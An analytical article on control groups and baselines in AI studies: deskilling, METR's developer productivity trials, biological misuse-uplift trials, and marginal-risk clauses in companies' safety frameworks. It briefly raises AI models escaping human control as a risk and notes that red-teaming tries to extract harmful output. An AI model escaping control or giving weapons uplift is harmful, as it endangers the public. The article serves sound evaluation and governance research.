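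But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, which screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant.

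Some of the gap probably reflects missed practice, since the control group had just practised on 11 problems, whereas most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. Some AI users may also have stopped trying, because the pay didn't depend on being right. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone forget how fractions work. The finding still matters for trials in which the same person alternates between assisted and unassisted cases. If people do worse just after losing the AI, their unassisted cases set too low a baseline, and the trial overestimates the AI's benefit. Doctors who learn something from the AI and apply it to their unassisted cases create the opposite bias.

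Training with an AI can make the same person better at some cases and worse at others. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study of 86 medical students, some of whom trained with an AI that was usually right but made one systematic error. When these students later worked alone, they repeated the AI's error but were slightly more accurate on other cases.

### Developers who won't work without AI

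METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into a different problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. In its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

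Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The comparator was strong because the developers knew their own code very well. The AI tools were from early 2025.

Becker and colleagues foresaw two possible problems for a later trial. Developers who relied heavily on AI might refuse to take part, and one participant had already said he probably wouldn't take part again. Developers' unaided skills might also fade, so a later trial could show a speedup because they had become slower without AI, even if they were no faster with it.

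METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). It also warned that the results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had probably made this worse by cutting pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

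A hypothetical developer has 100 tasks, each of which would take her 10 hours without AI. The AI halves the time on 40 of them and cuts it by 5% on the other 60.

| Tasks she submits (all figures invented) | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 | 770 | 23% |
| The 60, plus 10 of the 40 | 700 | 620 | 11% |

Randomisation can't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before the coin flip. The trial makes a fair comparison on an unrepresentative set of tasks. The same thing happens when developers decline to take part. If AI saves one developer 40% and another 5%, and the first refuses, the trial finds 5%.

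Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is worse, because it makes the comparison unfair. Suppose half of all tasks take 5 hours without AI and half take 15, and AI saves 20% on both, so the average falls from 10 hours to 8. If developers give up on half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the unassisted tasks they finish average only 8.3 hours, and the measured saving drops from 20% to 4%. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of their unassisted tasks.

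A reanalysis of METR's data provides some evidence on the size of the bias from withheld tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, presumably the kind of task they were most inclined to withhold.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers. That is reasonable for how much they would lose by giving up AI now, but less certain for how much faster they are than developers who never had it, because any loss of unaided skill would push the estimate up. The swing from 19% slower to 18% faster among the returning developers doesn't measure how much the AI improved either, because the tasks and the pay had changed, and the developers may have changed too.

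Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed participants down. Value and speed are different measures, and the survey respondents were not the trial participants. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

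METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. More people would comply with shorter, better-paid experiments, but these would cost more per hour. Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Randomising by developer, so that each uses AI for everything or nothing, would also reduce the selection of tasks, but more developers would refuse, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

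### Keeping a baseline

A hospital that hasn't yet introduced an AI can do so ward by ward, as the SCREEN trial did with its sepsis alerts. The wards still waiting then show how people who never had the AI perform at the same time and under the same conditions. If one of the Polish centres had waited until spring to introduce its AI, its detection rate in January would have shown how much of the decline came from the suspension of screening. However, some patients have to wait for a tool that may help them. The comparison also ends when the last ward gets the AI, possibly before any loss of skill has had time to appear, and it fails if staff on the waiting wards already consult a chatbot on their phones.

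Even after everyone has the AI, the hospital can hold regular sessions without it to measure what would happen in an outage. These sessions may also preserve skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that restoring the practice that AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for lost skill. But the Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, and their detection fell anyway. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

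Sessions without AI also put patients at risk. In the invented clinic, switching the AI off on one day in ten would lower overall detection by 0.4 percentage points, or 4 patients per thousand. Simulations avoid this risk, though people may behave differently in them. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a workshop in which staff who plan radiation treatment had to make a plan from scratch without their AI. The researchers saw it as a vivid example of deskilling, but such an exercise can show a loss of skill only if someone measured the same people's skill before they had the AI.

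Whether the sessions are worth holding depends on whether anyone will need the skill again. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications.

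The easiest precaution is a dated baseline, in which the hospital records how its staff perform before the AI arrives, on which cases and with which tools. Some AI companies' policies similarly fix a baseline at a past year. A dated baseline stays the same when people's skills decline, so it can reveal a loss that a comparison with today's unaided staff would hide. But it goes out of date as patients, equipment and staff change. Keeping a fixed set of test cases helps, provided nobody has seen the answers and the AI's developers haven't trained on them. Even then, a doctor who trained with AI from her first day has no pre-AI performance to record. The hospital could compare her with doctors who trained before AI, but they learned in different years and from different teachers.

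## What should the control group have in studies of misuse uplift?

A misuse-uplift study measures how much advice from an AI system helps people do something harmful, such as planning an attack with a biological weapon. Because a large effect is undesirable here, a company that wants to show its chatbot is safe gains from a strong comparator, whereas a company selling a diagnostic tool gains from a weak one.

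In the usual design, researchers randomly give some people an AI and the internet and others only the internet. They can't ask volunteers to do anything dangerous, so everyone works on a stand-in task, such as a written plan or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Many studies report the result as a ratio, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend as the main measure:

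U = score with AI ÷ score without AI.

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. If people with an AI score 60 out of 100, the ratio depends on what the control group had.

| Control group (all figures invented) | Score | Ratio | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 | 3.0 | How much the AI helps someone working alone |
| Internet and the right textbook | 30 | 2.0 | What the AI adds once people have found a good source |
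| Internet and twice the time | 40 | 1.5 | What the AI adds beyond saving time |
| Internet and last year's AI | 50 | 1.2 | What the new model adds to the old one |
| Internet and an expert to ask | 75 | 0.8 | Whether the AI can replace a trained accomplice |

Most studies use the control in the first row. It suits studies of a lone novice, who would otherwise search the web, but not studies of a group that already includes a microbiologist.

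### The 2024 studies and the developers' trials

In 2024, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, and OpenAI gave 100 people research questions about biological threats. In both studies, the control group had only the internet. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, later ran trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The table gives the results as Vaccaro and colleagues list them.

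| Study | Participants | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Not given | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Not given | 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Not given | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Claude 4 trial, 2025 | Not given | 1.5 | No |

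*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND study, so there was no sign of an effect. But each condition had only four to six teams, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. The control participants also had teammates. A person planning alone with only the internet would probably have done worse, and the AI might have helped them more.

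OpenAI's study was larger, with 25 people per condition. If its control group had used a textbook and no internet, the ratio would probably have been higher than 1.15 but would have measured the value of a search engine as well as the AI's. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested old models.

Anthropic measured different uplift from the same model in two trials. People using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 times as high as the control group in the first trial and 1.5 times as high in the second, so something about the participants, the task or the control group probably changed. The result also depends on the comparator. In the second trial, people using Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, but only about 1.7 times as high as people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

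Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the companies' studies have samples that are too small, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Their list of nine evaluations gives less support to the complaint about controls than to the other two. Eight of the nine compared groups of people or the same people under different conditions, but four don't give the number of participants and only one has public data. The complaint about controls applies better to red-teaming, where testers try to get harmful output from a model. Red-teaming reports rarely include what the same testers could have found with a search engine, and without that comparison they can't show uplift.

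### Two trials in real laboratories

Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

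Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet. After a second attempt, four of the five participants with the AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but its figures for the two attempts add up to only two. Either way, the final gap measures what the AI adds when an expert is available, and a novice with nobody to ask might gain more.

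Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy. If most of the control group can finish, the AI can't help much, so they recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without it. The next trial had the opposite problem, a task that was too hard.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI or with the internet only. The participants spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, without instruction, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

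The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured the AI. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 steps, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the control group (p = 0.059). The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on these novices, but not against a moderate one.

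A very hard task also makes the ratio unstable. If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with AI does, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of attacker possible. But a small trial could produce this result by chance. If ten people in a control group each had a 6.6% chance of success, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, all ten would fail about half the time.

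The internet-only group in this trial had fewer resources than a real novice would. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A control group with an expert to ask would probably have completed more tasks, making the AI look less useful. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier, so part of the benefit was speed, and the control group might have caught up in a longer trial. The ordinary internet was also a strong baseline, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

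In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the trial participants' chats and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, and the same trial with current models might therefore find a larger effect.

### A large gain on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be done entirely on a computer. The control group could search the internet with AI features turned off. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose less than the odds did, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold.

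The ten participants who did the written problems alternated between working with and without AI, so their assignment was not random. They may also have used what they learned from the AI on the problems they did without it, which would shrink the measured gain. The lack of randomisation is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

For one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, the researchers gave all the participants, including the control group, the published paper on which the problem was based. The control group scored 58% and the group with AI 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helps mainly by finding the relevant information, which the participants already had in the paper. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But if the explanation is right, much of the gain from AI on this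 kind of problem would disappear for anyone who already knew what to read.

The two large trials differed in their participants, models, time limits and measures of success as well as in the type of task, so their results do not establish that AI helps with thinking but not with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. To test whether the type of task matters, researchers would have to give the same people both a written and a practical version of the same task.

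Some developers now give the control group another AI. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with the company's new model, Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3, another developer's AI. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This comparison measures how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3 does, not how much Beam helps compared with the internet.

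One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have fallen from about 6.6 points to about 1.1. If that person had been assigned to the other group or had not taken part, Beam's ratio would have been about six times as high or more.

### Why outscoring an expert is not uplift

AI companies often compare a model's test score with that of human experts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result didn't show whether a novice could use the model to do anything they couldn't do before, and Hong and colleagues ran a trial to find out.

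The uplift ratio compares novices who use the model with novices who don't, so a comparison between a model and an expert measures neither quantity. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices answering practical virology questions scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. The uplift is the increase from 5.1% to 27.7%, and it would be the same if the experts had scored 60%.

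A model could outscore every expert on a test and still give novices no uplift if they don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice with a failed experiment may not be able to describe the problem that way. A model that scores below the experts could also give a lot of uplift to someone who knows nothing.

The experts' score does help with interpreting the size of an effect, because it shows that novices with AI scored higher than experts with the internet on this test. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so they were not at their best. The test also involved no laboratory work.

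### Keeping the control group away from AI

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in various fields. Seven of the 16 trials they discussed were at least partly about worst-case misuse. Only one of the interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how AI companies design their own trials.

The interviewees described control groups that ranged from basic internet search to human experts and other software. They also pointed out that "no AI" is hard to define, since ordinary tools now include AI. Search engines, for example, show AI-written summaries. Hong's and Zhang's teams both kept these summaries from their control participants, who therefore had something like the internet of a few years ago. That is the right comparison for measuring how much chatbots have changed what novices can do. It doesn't measure what one more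 model from a company would add, because people without access to that model would use another.

Contamination happens when people in the control group use the AI anyway. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but a participant in an uplift trial can open a chatbot on a phone. If a share *a* of the AI group and a share *c* of the control group use AI, and everyone who uses it benefits equally, then

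measured gain = (*a* − *c*) × gain from using AI.

If 90% of the AI group and 15% of the control group use the model, and using it adds 16 points, the trial will measure a gain of only 12 points. In a misuse study, this underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

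The interviewees suggested several remedies. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block AI websites, monitor what people use, and keep the two groups in separate places. After the trial, they can offer an amnesty so that participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay. Researchers can also avoid giving people a reason to cheat. Most of the people doing the written problems for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to break the rules. But they also had less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

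People's expectations of the AI can also affect how hard they try. The sham system in the colonoscopy trial controlled for this, but participants would recognize a sham chatbot from its first answer. Hong and colleagues could hide group assignments only from the people who assessed the results. Reflection could hide the models' names from its participants because both groups had a working AI.

Researchers should remove the effect of participants' expectations if they want to know how good the model's advice is, because expectations are then a source of error. But a real novice might attempt something dangerous only because they believe an AI will help them succeed, and then the belief is part of the uplift.

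The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also wanted researchers to agree on standard control conditions for common settings and to state which existing tools the AI would replace. This would make trials easier to compare, although a fixed set of tools would go out of date as ordinary software changes.

### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests taken by AI models, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix. Its questions about the human baseline don't settle what a control group should have, because a company could answer them all by comparing its model with experts, which wouldn't show whether the model helps novices. A company without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and give another point of comparison. The report should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule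 out" a dangerous capability. If details are too sensitive to publish, the standard recommends that the company show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* deals with the control group directly. Four of its 33 guidelines are the most relevant:

- Researchers should specify and justify the control condition, which may be no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. Nothing but the AI should differ between the groups.
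- Both groups should use the same interface apart from the AI.
- Researchers should track who actually used AI. The main result should compare the groups as assigned, with an estimate for people who followed the rules as a check.
- The title should name the comparison.

Hong and colleagues followed the first of these closely in one respect, by training everyone to use AI before randomising them. The training therefore can't explain a difference between the groups. Neither their title nor the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper mentions the internet-only comparison, but both trials came out before the guidelines.

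The guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new effect, because false positives could set a bad precedent in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues instead keep the usual threshold of 0.05 and ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Their argument is stronger for misuse studies. A strict threshold protects against wrongly announcing that a model is dangerous, but a company might treat a result that misses the threshold as evidence of safety.

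### Which lessons from medicine apply?

Non-inferiority trials address that last problem by testing a result against a limit fixed in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same approach for claims that a model is safe, and give a five-fold increase as an example of a worrying effect. The interval for the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial has an upper end of 2.62, so the trial would meet a limit of five but not a limit of two.

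The case for testing the AI alone also applies here. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so novices could probably get more out of the models with practice. A trial with today's novices measures only how much users gain from a model now. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse this with how much users will gain after a few years of getting better at using it.

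Other lessons don't carry over, because a medical trial can enrol the doctors who will use the tool, but researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, who had agreed to follow safety rules and were paid by the hour. An attacker might be more persistent, have more money or have friends with training, and each of these could change how much the AI helps.

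Misuse studies have no equivalent of usual care. A hospital can record which references its doctors use, but nobody can survey attackers about theirs. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit description of the attacker, including their skills, motives and resources. Researchers can then give the control group what that person would have. This lets readers see and criticize the basis for the choice, though the description may still be inaccurate.

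Average effects are also less useful in misuse studies than in medicine. A hospital treats thousands of patients, so an average gain of a few points is worth having. The danger from misuse may come from the one person in a thousand who succeeds, and a trial of 150 people will probably include no one like that. The Kimi user who scored 56 points may be closer to the person of concern than the other nine, but one participant isn't enough to measure how much an AI changes what such people can do.

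*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. States start from a high level, so they may gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more. Each kind of user would need its own control group. For a state, that group would be specialists in a well-equipped laboratory rather than novices with a search engine.

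## Should a new model be compared with a world without AI or with models already released?

In the invented example of five control groups, people with a new AI scored three times as high as people with only the internet, but 1.2 times as high as people with last year's AI. The company that made the new AI could therefore describe the added danger as large or small, depending on which group it uses for comparison. That choice can affect which safeguards it adds, such as filters that block questions about weapons, and whether it releases the model.

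A model's marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the model and a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its cause. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can give a reliable figure for their total probability. It is easier to tell whether one model helps an attacker more than another does.

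*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. A danger that only AI creates, such as an AI escaping human control, poses no risk in a world without AI, so all of its risk is marginal compared with that world.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The label is loose, since chatbots already existed then. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently state which baseline they used.

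They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because every new model could then look safe next to the last one while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that companies state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it gets too high.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body for the largest AI developers, points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, an attack may be easier today even for someone who never uses a chatbot, and a simple comparison with 2023 would count that change as an effect of AI.

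### Ten small increases

Suppose the risk of a certain kind of attack was 2% a year in 2023, and each of ten new models multiplies that risk by 1.05.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Yearly risk | Increase over previous stage of release | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.00% | – | – |
| After the 1st release | 2.10% | 5% | 5% |
| After the 5th release | 2.55% | 5% | 28% |
| After the 9th release | 3.10% | 5% | 55% |
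| After the 10th release | 3.26% | 5% | 63% |

The last figure comes from raising 1.05 to the tenth power, which gives 1.63. A rule against any release that adds more than 10% to the existing risk would allow all ten releases. A rule that caps the risk at 50% above its 2023 level would stop the ninth. Five companies releasing two models each could reach ten releases in a year. A company could also get around the first rule by splitting a 20% increase, which the rule would block in a single model, across four successive models that each add just under 5%.

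Percentages can also mislead because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause than from a rare one. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should state increases in absolute terms. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill one, a 5% rise means 5,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks but one more every 20 years from sharks. In the table, the first release adds 0.10 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.16, though each is a 5% increase.

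Absolute figures don't stop risk from accumulating, because every release in the table would still pass a limit of 0.2 points per release. Preventing accumulation requires a limit on the total risk. Koessler and colleagues describe such a limit for American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An equivalent for AI would require adding up the risk across companies, which is hard for any one company to do.

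The pre-AI baseline also overstates how much one company would reduce the risk by cancelling its release. If the tenth company cancels, the yearly risk falls by 0.16 points, not by the 1.26 points that have built up since 2023. The post-AI baseline measures the change from the tenth release, while the pre-AI baseline measures the total increase from all ten. A limit based on 2023 would also penalise whichever company came ninth, even though its model was no worse than the first eight, and this could encourage companies to rush their releases.

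### What the companies have committed to

Most large AI companies have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

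| Company | Version that Williams and colleagues examined | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Google might adjust security if public models had similar capabilities and weaker security |
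| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon looks for a material gain over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test has an odd consequence if applied literally. If two companies each release a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen using the other one. This is true even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

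OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it came out. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

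In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept the argument that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a further revision from April, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that addition but criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

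Anthropic has moved furthest. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, though by then it had also added the broader clause in the table. It dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

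Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
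- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is level with it or ahead, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The burden of proof has also shifted, because OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the company to keep its safeguards if it can't tell how careful its rivals are, while Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply under the same uncertainty.

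In return, if Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must approve the risk report.

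Anthropic still uses a 2023 baseline for one of its danger thresholds, the one for new biological weapons. This threshold concerns work for which a well-funded team would need a world-leading specialist if, for example, the best AI models available were those of 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a different choice of baseline. One way a model can cross it is by doubling the rate of AI progress relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would now have slowed to 4 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and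 a steady trend may simply continue. That is reasonable for an alarm, but comparing progress with its past rate would understate how much AI contributes to research.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has separate commitments on safety and security. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, on security, as allowing a company to assess its risk relative to open models, which anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free. It is less clear whether a company may use the same comparison for safety, for example to justify weaker limits on what its chatbot will help with.

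### Why a company might look at its competitors

A safeguard on one model may achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people would use company A's model to plan attacks if it had no safeguards, and A's safeguards stop all of them. Company B then releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If 90 of the 100 know about B's model and can easily switch to it, A's safeguards prevent 10 attempts instead of 100, for the same cost. A might reasonably spend the money on something that protects more people.

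Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument about safeguards depends on how many attackers switch to B's model. If only 50 of the 100 know about it and can get it to work, A's safeguards still stop the other 50. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is the most dangerous, and a model that people have to download and run may be harder to use than a familiar chatbot. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, so a second unprotected model may help even those who already have the first.

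The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one conversation in a million with a poorly safeguarded chatbot leads someone to harm themselves, a company that weakens its safeguards adds one case per million conversations, however many cases its rival already causes. The same is true of bad health advice. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double. With ten such models, it is 9.6%. These figures would be lower if the models shared flaws, and higher if escaped models helped one another.

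A company also has to find out whether its rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't be sure about its own model will find a competitor's even harder to judge. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in announcements and keep their safeguards secret. Some companies have collaborated on evaluations, which would help, but the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined don't explain how a company would make these judgments. The company also has an incentive to conclude that its rival is dangerous, because it can then save money on safeguards.

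Even correct judgments could erode standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, three companies are at 80, and a newcomer enters at 20. All three could drop to 21 and still meet one of OpenAI's conditions, that they remain more protective than the newcomer. Its other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, should prevent this. But each company would apply that condition only to its own change, and three small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

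### Who is responsible for the total?

A broader objection is that marginal reasoning makes an unacceptable total risk seem normal. Other industries don't usually set safety standards this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of how other aircraft perform.

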